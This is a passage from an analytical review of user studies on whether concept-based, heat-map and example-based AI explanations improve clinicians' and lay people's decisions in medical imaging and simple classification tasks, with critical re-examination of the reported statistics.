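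The fixed order of the phases makes all these comparisons harder to interpret. In phase 3, nearly every clinician was seeing the same lesions for the third time, so greater confidence could come from the explanations or from familiarity with the images and the task. Memory is less of a problem for accuracy, because recognising a lesion doesn't help much unless the clinician has also learned the diagnosis. Chanda and colleagues could have separated the effect of the explanations from that of familiarity by showing half the clinicians the explanations first and the diagnosis alone later.

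### Why did a later study find a gain in accuracy?

Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, repeated the comparison with 76 dermatologists and tracked their eye movements. Each diagnosed eight melanomas and eight nevi, first with the plain diagnosis and at least two weeks later with explanations. This time the gain was significant:

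| | 2024 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| System's own balanced accuracy | 81% | 86.5% |
| Clinicians with plain diagnosis | 72.3% | 79.9% |
| Clinicians with explanations | 73.2% | 82.7% |
| Gain | 0.9 points | 2.8 points |
| Approximate 95% range for the gain | −1.0 to 2.8 | 0.6 to 5.0 |
| Clinicians who did better | 45% | 45% |
| Clinicians who did worse | 29% | 26% |

With 16 images per person, a gain of 2.8 points is about one more correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists.

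Chanda and colleagues suggest three reasons for the larger gain. The dermatologists in 2025 only had to diagnose, while those in 2024 also had to rate their confidence and trust. The newer system was more accurate. It also showed only its highest-confidence sign, so the dermatologists had less to take in and the sign was more likely to be right.

These are all plausible, but the studies may not conflict. The ranges in the table, calculated from the published significance tests, overlap. The two gains differ by 1.9 points, give or take about 2.8, so chance alone could explain the difference. The shares of clinicians who did better or worse were also nearly identical in the two studies.

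If the difference is real, the better system is a plausible explanation, because following advice helps more when the advice is better. In the 753 cases with eye-tracking results, dermatologists agreed with the system 644 times without explanations and 658 times with them. For cases the system got wrong, the paper reports only that the two phases did not differ significantly.

The plain diagnosis again always came first. Chanda and colleagues cite research showing that doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before. That makes memory less of a concern, but the dermatologists could still have been more practised or attentive the second time.

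The eye-tracking results provide little evidence about how the explanations worked. Dermatologists' eyes paused more often when they disagreed with the system than when they agreed, averaging 19.6 pauses against 14.2 without explanations and 22.7 against 16.7 with them. They may have been examining the system's reasons, or the lesions they disagreed about may have been harder to diagnose. The extra pauses with explanations may only reflect having more on the screen to look at.

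The newer system is harder to audit. In the 2024 version, the diagnosis followed from the number of signs. The 2025 version has a separate output for the diagnosis, which the researchers added so that the network could also learn from images without labelled signs. The displayed sign can therefore be present in the mole without being the reason for the diagnosis. Since readers see only one sign, they can't check the two-sign rule either. Engineers could hide the sign and check whether the diagnosis changes.

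A fetal ultrasound study found a pattern similar to the 2024 melanoma results. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), ten clinicians estimated fetal age from 65 images at each of three stages. Their average error was 23.5 days without help, 15.7 days with the model's prediction, and 14.3 days with both the prediction and explanations. Only the first improvement was statistically significant, but with only ten participants, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from explanations.

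### Explanations that persuade when the model is wrong

A clinician can also compare a concept with an example. Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2025), in *Proto-Caps*, describe a lung-nodule model that does this in three steps:

1. The network turns the scan into a short list of numbers for each of eight attributes, such as spiculation or margin.
2. For each attribute, it finds the closest stored prototype. The prototype's rating becomes the attribute score, and a similar nodule from the training data serves as its picture.
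3. The model calculates the malignancy rating from the eight prototypes.

If the patient's nodule has spikes but the prototype image for spiculation shows a smooth one, a radiologist can see that the model has probably misjudged spiculation. The malignancy rating depends on the same prototype, so the radiologist has reason to doubt that rating too.

Gallée and colleagues tested this link by predicting from the attribute errors whether the malignancy rating would be right. The predictions were 94.1% accurate, which they call a strong relationship, but always guessing "right" would have been 93.1% accurate, because that is how often the malignancy ratings were right. Better evidence comes from their other test, which showed a moderate to strong correlation between the parts of the network's internal values that matter for the attributes and those that matter for malignancy.

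In an earlier reader study, *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024) had six radiologists assess 36 nodules. For 12 nodules, they saw only the malignancy rating. For another 12 they also saw attribute scores, and for the last 12 they saw scores and example pictures. The researchers chose the cases so that the model was wrong on half of them.

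| Compared with the rating alone | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with scores | Higher | About the same |
| Accuracy with scores and pictures | Highest | Lower |
| Confidence in the model with explanations | About the same | Tended to be higher |

The radiologists liked the explanations because they used radiologists' own criteria, though this familiarity may also make a wrong answer convincing. Five of the six agreed that the scores helped them judge malignancy, and three said the same of the pictures.

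The study is small. Each version had 12 nodules and the model was wrong on half, so each radiologist saw only about six wrong answers with pictures. Each version also used different nodules, which may explain some of the differences between versions. The radiologists saw a single slice instead of a full 3D scan and had no patient history. Gallée and colleagues suggest that this made them less confident and easier to influence.

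The study also doesn't show whether the explanations would help or harm overall, because that depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose explanations add 5 points to a radiologist's accuracy when the model is right and take away 20 when it is wrong (invented figures). If the model is right a fraction p of the time, the overall change is

5p − 20(1 − p).

This is a loss of 7.5 points when the model is right 50% of the time, as in the study, zero at 80%, and a gain of about 3 points at 93%. A hospital would also have to consider which errors increase, since a missed cancer is usually worse than an unnecessary follow-up scan.

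In the 2025 paper, Gallée and colleagues recommend using Proto-Caps mainly during development and testing. In the clinic, it would serve as a warning system that activates only when the model's output suggests that the radiologist has missed a malignant nodule, so the radiologist would decide first, without the model's influence. This is a sensible response to the results, but the reader study did not test this use, and a false warning would still come with a persuasive explanation.

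### Three kinds of explanation for cancer staging

Doctors use the TNM system to describe how far a cancer has spread. T stands for the main tumour, N for nearby lymph nodes and M for metastases elsewhere in the body. Written criteria determine the stage, so staging is well suited to rule-based explanations. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, Baskerville, Willaime and colleagues (2026) asked ten radiologists from eight British institutions to stage lung cancers from PET-CT scans, which combine an image of metabolic activity with an anatomical one.

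No real AI took part. A consultant radiologist's reports supplied the recommendations and explanations, and the researchers altered one recommendation for each participant to create a disagreement. For each patient, the radiologist first chose a stage, then saw the recommendation, and then saw an explanation, with a chance to revise the stage after each. Every participant staged three patients, one with each kind of explanation:

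| Explanation | Faults it could reveal | Mental effort | Willingness to adopt (median, 1 to 5) | Usefulness (median, 1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | Missed or falsely detected lesions | Low | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Plot of learned features | Faulty criteria for classifying lesions | High, because it was abstract | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Decision tree | Faulty criteria and subtle classification errors | High, because it was detailed | 4.0 | 4.0 |

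Six radiologists ranked the heat map first. Many found the decision tree closer to clinical reasoning but more than they needed for simple cases. Baskerville and colleagues recommend letting users choose how much detail they see, which fits these comments.

The columns on faults and effort come from interviews. A language model sorted the comments into themes, and a researcher checked the results. The interviews show which errors radiologists thought they could find, but the paper does not report how many noticed the altered recommendation with each kind of explanation. It also has no separate measure of workload.

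The ratings also call for caution. Baskerville and colleagues report that all three explanations were significantly useful, but they compared the scores with 1, the lowest score on the scale, and almost any set of answers would pass that test. The ten radiologists, who all co-authored the paper, always saw the heat map first and the decision tree last.

The radiologists' decisions are more informative. Across about 30 cases, only one radiologist changed the stage after seeing an explanation, though some had already changed it after seeing the recommendation. Keeping the original stage may have been right, particularly when the recommendation was wrong, but the explanations affected attitudes more than decisions.

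One feature plot revealed that the mock system classified lesions by their distance from the main tumour, which is too simple. Participants often blamed such faults on the explanation rather than the AI, and most ranked the feature plots last. Developers who choose explanations by popularity might therefore discard the kind that best exposes their model's mistakes.

### What is in clinical use?

None of these papers describes a concept-based system in routine use. Chanda and colleagues tested their 2024 system under artificial conditions and consider its current outlines unsuitable for clinics. The Proto-Caps results come from a questionnaire, and the staging system was a mock-up.

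Simpler systems have got further in clinical testing. Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics*, reviewed 11 studies that collected data from patients as they came in. The AI systems in the pooled results gave a score or a class, such as "melanoma" or "benign", and the review lists none that gave dermoscopic signs. One of these systems, DERM, sorted lesions into seven classes at two clinics.

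Only one study in the pooled results tested dermatologists working with AI. It included 22 dermatologists, 38 melanomas and 190 other lesions:

| | Melanomas found | Other lesions correctly classified |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists alone | 84.2% | 72.1% |
| AI alone | 81.6% | 88.9% |
| Dermatologists with AI | 91.9% | 83.7% |

The dermatologists and the AI together found more melanomas than either did alone, although only about three more than the dermatologists. The AI gave only a malignancy score between 0 and 1, so clinicians can benefit from a system that doesn't explain itself. The study had no version with the signs, so it is unknown whether they would have added anything.

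The best prospective evidence for using explicit concepts comes from pregnancy scans. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation of a concept-based ultrasound system with 46 clinicians at six hospitals. The clinicians found its outlines of anatomical structures useful in 72.4% of cases. The group was unusually large, but its favourable opinion does not show that the clinicians made better decisions.

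Ud Din and colleagues found only one real-time deployment among 51 studies, and it used heat maps instead of concepts. In an emergency department, 45 physicians saw an accurate model's predictions, each with a heat map, and did not change their diagnoses. Concepts might have been more convincing, since a physician can dispute "fluid at the base of the left lung" more easily than a coloured patch. But more convincing explanations would help patients only if the physicians could also tell when the model was wrong.

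## Do these explanations help people decide better?

An explanation may improve a person's decisions, or it may only change how the person feels about them. Researchers measure at least six outcomes, and each has its own weakness:

| Outcome | Usual measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of the person's decisions that are right | Gains when the AI is right can hide losses when it is wrong |
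| Reliance | Agreement with right outputs and with wrong outputs | The two need separate counts, and many studies include few wrong outputs |
| Confidence | Rating of one's own decision | It can rise for wrong decisions too |
| Trust | Rating of the system | More trust in an unreliable system does harm |
| Speed | Time per case | A quick decision may be an unchecked one |
| Preference | Ranking of several explanations | People may like an explanation that misleads them |

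*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) analysed 82 user studies and notes that most papers concentrate on understanding, trust and performance. Of the 274 healthcare papers in the last round of screening, 84 had no evaluation with users.

For a task with two possible answers, accuracy follows directly from reliance. If the AI is right on a share p of the cases, then

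person's accuracy = p × R + (1 − p) × W,

where R is the person's accuracy when the AI is right and W is their accuracy when it is wrong. Someone who always follows the AI has R = 100% and W = 0%, and so exactly matches its accuracy. A good explanation would raise W without lowering R.

To measure the effect of an explanation, researchers need a comparison group that sees the same AI, with the same errors, but no explanation. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours from 25 MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heat map. The heat map added only 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant. Comparing only the first and last figures would suggest that explainable AI adds six points, but most of that gain came from the prediction.

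### Phishing emails and sparrows

Bogani and colleagues included such a group in two experiments with 705 people recruited online. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people decided which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. The sparrows were unfamiliar, unlike emails, but a feature such as a striped chest is easier to check for than a concept such as "operational tone", which is open to interpretation.

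Each person classified ten items without learning whether their answers were right. A concept bottleneck model with six concepts classified eight of the ten correctly. One group worked unaided, the second saw the model's label, and the third also saw which concepts the model had detected. The fourth could also change those concepts and see the label update.

| Support | Emails | Birds | Birds, model right | Birds, model wrong |
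|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% | 74% | about 69% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
| Label and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
| Label and changeable concepts | 83% | 83% | 89% | 60% |

The "about" figures come from the formula above and could be off by four or five points because the published percentages are rounded.

For emails, people did better with any of the three kinds of AI support than alone, and the three did not differ significantly. For birds, both concept groups significantly beat the unaided group, while the label-only group did not. This doesn't show that concepts work better than labels, because the direct comparison between them was not significant. The experiment doesn't rule out a useful benefit either, since the published figures are compatible with anything from a 7% fall to a doubling in the odds of a right answer when people can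 change the concepts.

The last column is more worrying because people seemed to do worse with the model's help than without it on birds that the model got wrong. Fixed concepts did not prevent this, though the gap between the unaided group and the fixed-concept group just missed significance (p = 0.058). For emails, however, people with fixed concepts resisted the model's errors better than people with only the label, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.047). The group that could change the concepts had no significant advantage on the same emails.

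Some of the concepts were misnamed or poorly detected. The bird concept that participants saw as "warm-coloured eyebrow" was trained on labels for a buff nape, which is the back of the neck, and the one they saw as "crested head" was trained on labels for a brown crown, which is not a crest. The detector for requests to open an attachment found only 7% of those requests in test emails. A system with better concepts might do better, but many real systems will have similar faults.

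### The people who changed the concepts

About a third of the people who could change concepts never did (31 of 87 for emails and 30 of 86 for birds). When Bogani and colleagues removed those 30 people from the bird results, the group's accuracy rose from 83% to 86%. The 86% was significantly better than the label-only group's 79%, though only just (p = 0.049).

The comparison suffers from self-selection because people were assigned to the groups at random but chose whether to use the feature. The published figures imply that the non-users were right about 77% of the time. If they were less interested in sparrows, the label-only group presumably contained similar people, who were not removed from that group.

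Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that it explains the whole result, because removing non-users from the email study brought no comparable improvement. The two studies differ less than that suggests. Removing non-users raised the odds of a right answer from 1.65 to 2.04 times those of the unaided group for emails, and from 1.98 to 2.69 times for birds.

Comparing different birds seen by the same people gives better evidence. Participants were right on 88% of the birds for which they changed a concept and 79% of the others, and the difference remained among people who had changed a concept at least once. But they may have changed concepts mainly for birds whose markings they could see clearly, which could also explain the difference. For emails, changing a concept made no significant difference.

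It is also unclear whether the feature helped people catch errors. Bogani and colleagues attribute the improvement after the exclusion mainly to the birds the model misclassified, where accuracy rose from 60% to 65%. But those birds were only a fifth of the cases, so this gain added one percentage point to overall accuracy, while the rise from 89% to 91% on the other birds added 1.6 points. The users' lead over the label-only group was significant only for birds the model classified correctly.

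All these results exclude another 38% of the original participants in the bird task, mostly because they failed attention checks. Of the 196 who failed, 130 were in the unaided group. The people left in that group were probably unusually attentive, so the AI may improve on working alone by more than the table shows.

Confidence and trust did not follow accuracy closely. Confidence did not differ between the email groups. For birds, it was higher with changeable concepts than with no help, but not significantly higher than with the label alone. Overall trust in the model was about the same in all the AI groups. People who had used the interactive feature agreed less that the system "can perform the task better than a novice human user". That statement was true for birds, since the model was right on 80% of them and unaided novices on 73%, so the lower trust may have been worse judgement in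 that case.

### Dermatologists and Blackjack players

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) studied experts and lay people. The experts were 12 doctors, consultants and trainees who knew dermatology. They classified ten photographs as melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model classified seven correctly. Every expert saw the model's answer and its concepts, and could change the concept scores with sliders. Some also saw heat maps.

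The experts were right 78.3% of the time. No group worked unaided, saw only the model's answer, or saw the concepts without sliders, so the study cannot show whether the answer, the concepts or the sliders helped. The experts might have done as well unaided. The only comparison was between experts who had heat maps (81.7% right) and those who did not (75.0%), and the difference was not significant.

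The experts agreed with the model's original answer 65.6% of the time when they moved a slider and 81.8% of the time when they did not. Furby and colleagues interpret this as better-adjusted trust, because 65.6% is close to the model's 70% accuracy. However, over ten images, a doctor who accepted the model's three wrong answers and four of its seven right ones would also agree with it 70% of the time, and would make only four correct diagnoses. The experts may also have moved the sliders because they already disagreed with the model.

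The lay study had 104 people, mostly university staff and students, who played Blackjack in eight groups of 13. One model chose the recommended move 98.9% of the time and the other 81.3%. The concepts described the cards, such as the total of the player's hand. These were the players' accuracies, leaving out the groups that also saw heat maps:

| Display | With the accurate model | With the less accurate model |
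|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Answer and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Sliders added, player did not use them | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Sliders added, player used them | 83.8% | 84.3% |

People did better with concepts than with the answer alone (p = 0.042), but the test was one-sided. A two-sided test, which also allows for harm, would give a p-value of about 0.08, which is not significant. Using the sliders had no significant effect. Even the best group in the table would probably have done better by always following the accurate model.

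Every player played the first game without AI, and accuracy in those games was 74.4%. Practice could therefore explain part of the later improvement. Bogani and colleagues add that Blackjack is an unusual use of concept models and that a sliding scale makes little sense for a yes-or-no fact about a card.

The study is more informative about how people use corrections. In the simulations described earlier, a program replaces wrong concepts with right ones, but real users also experiment. Nearly half of the experts' 93 changes and two-thirds of the players' 243 were "feature adjustments", which include moving a slider back and forth to see how the model reacts. The changes often made the concepts more accurate but usually did not improve the model's final answer, except with the less accurate Blackjack model. Simulated corrections therefore probably overstate what users will achieve.

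### What 51 imaging studies add

Ud Din and colleagues searched five databases up to November 2025 and found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical-imaging AI. The median study had ten participants. The review rates 31 studies as having a high risk of bias, 13 as moderate and 8 as low. These add up to 52, so at least one count is wrong, but most of the studies were still rated high risk. The review automatically gave that rating to any study with fewer than ten clinicians.

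| Outcome | Studies that measured it directly | Positive | Mixed | None or negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 2 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 2 |
| Clinical decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 5 |
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| Safety when the AI is wrong | 6 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Some of the 23 positive results for decisions come from comparing explained AI with no AI at all, so they don't isolate the effect of the explanation. The review counts the neurosurgeons' result as positive, although almost all of their improvement came from the AI's prediction rather than its explanation. Only six studies directly tested safety, and their results were the poorest.

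Heat maps and similar displays of important image regions or features appeared in 37 studies. Clinicians often rated them well, but the better studies found little effect on decisions. In one of these, with 28 clinicians, more detailed explanations of a breast cancer model lowered diagnostic accuracy. Ud Din and colleagues also cite an experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 mammography decisions, in which neither heat maps nor heat maps with numerical attributes reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions. They left it out of the main analysis because people had drawn the explanations by hand.

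Explanations that use examples, such as similar cases or an altered image that would change the diagnosis, did best in the review. In the review's highest-rated study of such explanations, 118 participants preferred altered images to two kinds of heat map. The review counts these participants among its 861 clinicians, but they were not medical experts, and their preference is weak evidence about diagnosis. Two small studies from one research group are more relevant, and they produced both of the positive safety results. In one, ten clinicians saw evidence for and against a diagnosis, and their accuracy improved. In the other, 16 clinicians saw similar past cases, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%.

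Only six studies tested concept-based explanations. The review considers these explanations promising, partly because it groups the Proto-Caps reader study with the failures of heat maps. That study tested attribute scores and example pictures, which made radiologists more confident in wrong answers. The review also does not cite the 2024 melanoma experiment with 116 clinicians, in which concepts did not significantly improve accuracy over the diagnosis alone. Counting both results as evidence about concepts weakens the case for preferring them to heat maps.

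### Heat maps and concepts for prostate MRI

The most direct comparison in Ud Din and colleagues' review comes from three studies of prostate MRI. In the first, ten radiologists rated heat maps poorly. In a companion study, also with ten radiologists, heat maps did not improve the accuracy of lesion detection. In the third, seven readers used an interactive system that explained its answers with established radiological features, and the results were positive. Ud Din and colleagues conclude that the type of explanation matters at least as much as whether there is one.

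The original papers support this less well than the summary suggests. *Why Are Explainable AI Methods for Prostate Lesion Detection Rated Poorly* (2024), one of the two heat-map studies, reports that explanations improved radiologists' performance by up to 20%, although their poor ratings of some methods would suggest the opposite. The gain is uncertain because each radiologist saw only four images with each method and five with none, and the 20% figure is for the best of several methods.

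Trombley, Gulum and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test in *Evaluating Uncertainty-Based Deep Learning Explanations for Prostate Lesion Detection*. On a scale from 0 to 100, the F1 score was 58.8 for radiologists alone, 63.9 with a heat map, and 66.8 when the map also showed how certain each highlighted area was. The confidence intervals overlapped, so chance may explain some of the improvement.

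Both studies hid the model's answer and showed only the map. This avoids one bias, but a radiologist who saw a bright spot on the map could still guess that the model had found a lesion there. Any gain could therefore come from guessing the prediction rather than understanding it.

*Interactive Explainable Deep Learning Model Informs Prostate Cancer Diagnosis at MRI* (Hamm, Baumgärtner and colleagues) describes a network trained to find lesions and justify its classifications with features from PI-RADS, the standard scheme for rating how suspicious a prostate lesion looks. For lesions in the uncertain middle category, non-experts' confidence rose from 3.4 to 4.1 on a five-point scale, and they read the scans 58 seconds faster. The paper's summary of results does not report a gain in readers' accuracy or a comparison with the same AI without explanations. Experts judged 80% of the explanations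 accurate, and faster, more confident readers might miss the errors in the rest.

The heat-map studies measured whether radiologists found lesions, while the main results for concepts are about confidence and speed. The two groups of studies also used different systems and readers. Concepts may well be better for this task, but these studies cannot show that they are.

### When are explanations likely to help?

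Bogani and colleagues suggest three conditions for these explanations to help: people should be unsure of the answer, the concepts should be objective and easy to recognise, and people should interact with the concepts. All three are sensible, but the evidence for them is indirect. The email and bird tasks differed in familiarity, clarity of concepts and type of material, so we cannot tell from the experiments which difference mattered.

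The condition that concepts be clear has the most support. Two researchers independently labelled the test items and agreed on 90% of the bird concepts but only 74% of the email concepts. In the melanoma study, where concepts added little, clinicians often chose different signs for the same lesion. Such disagreement about whether a concept is present makes it hard to use that concept to catch errors.

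The concepts also have to be right. In an exploratory analysis of birds that the model classified correctly, wrong concepts tended to make people reject the right answer only if they could not change the concepts. The difference between the two groups was barely significant (p = 0.042). If it is real, letting people correct concepts may keep them from rejecting a right answer because one concept is wrong.

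The two safety studies with positive results suggest that the display should also make people compare alternatives. Evidence against a diagnosis gives a reader something to weigh, whereas a list of supporting signs mostly encourages agreement. This is tentative because the studies included only 26 clinicians in total.

### Do results from lay people apply to experts?

Experts have less to gain from an AI's answer because they can judge a case without it. In a test with nine clinicians and 250 cases, *Automated MRI system for clinically significant prostate cancer detection* found that AI assistance barely changed senior radiologists' results but significantly improved those of general radiologists and urologists. *Clinical readiness of artificial intelligence in urology and andrology*, a review, also reports signs that less experienced readers gain most.

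Those results concern AI assistance, but explanations may help experienced people more than beginners. In the melanoma study, the clinicians most involved in dermoscopy gained more from the explanations than those who rarely used it. Lay people could use the bird concepts because the instructions could define each in a sentence, but a beginner cannot learn to recognise an irregular pigment network that quickly. An experiment with lay people may therefore overestimate how much a specialist would gain from the AI's answer and underestimate how much they would gain from its reasons.

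Corrections may also affect experts and other users differently. In the studies by Furby and colleagues, experts agreed with the model less often on images where they moved a slider, while Blackjack players agreed with it more often when they moved one. Expertise may not be the cause, because the tasks were so different, but it would be unsafe to assume doctors will respond as the players did.

The finding that many people ignore the interactive feature does seem to carry over. Five of the 12 dermatology experts and 29 of the 52 Blackjack players who had sliders never moved one. These proportions are at least as high as in the email and bird studies, where a third of participants never changed a concept. Clinicians in a busy clinic would probably use the feature even less.

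Almost none of these findings carry over to grid operators. Unlike labelling a bird, planning for a grid has many possible answers, and a power flow calculation can test each one. The GridOptions evaluation did not measure over-reliance or the effect of explanations.
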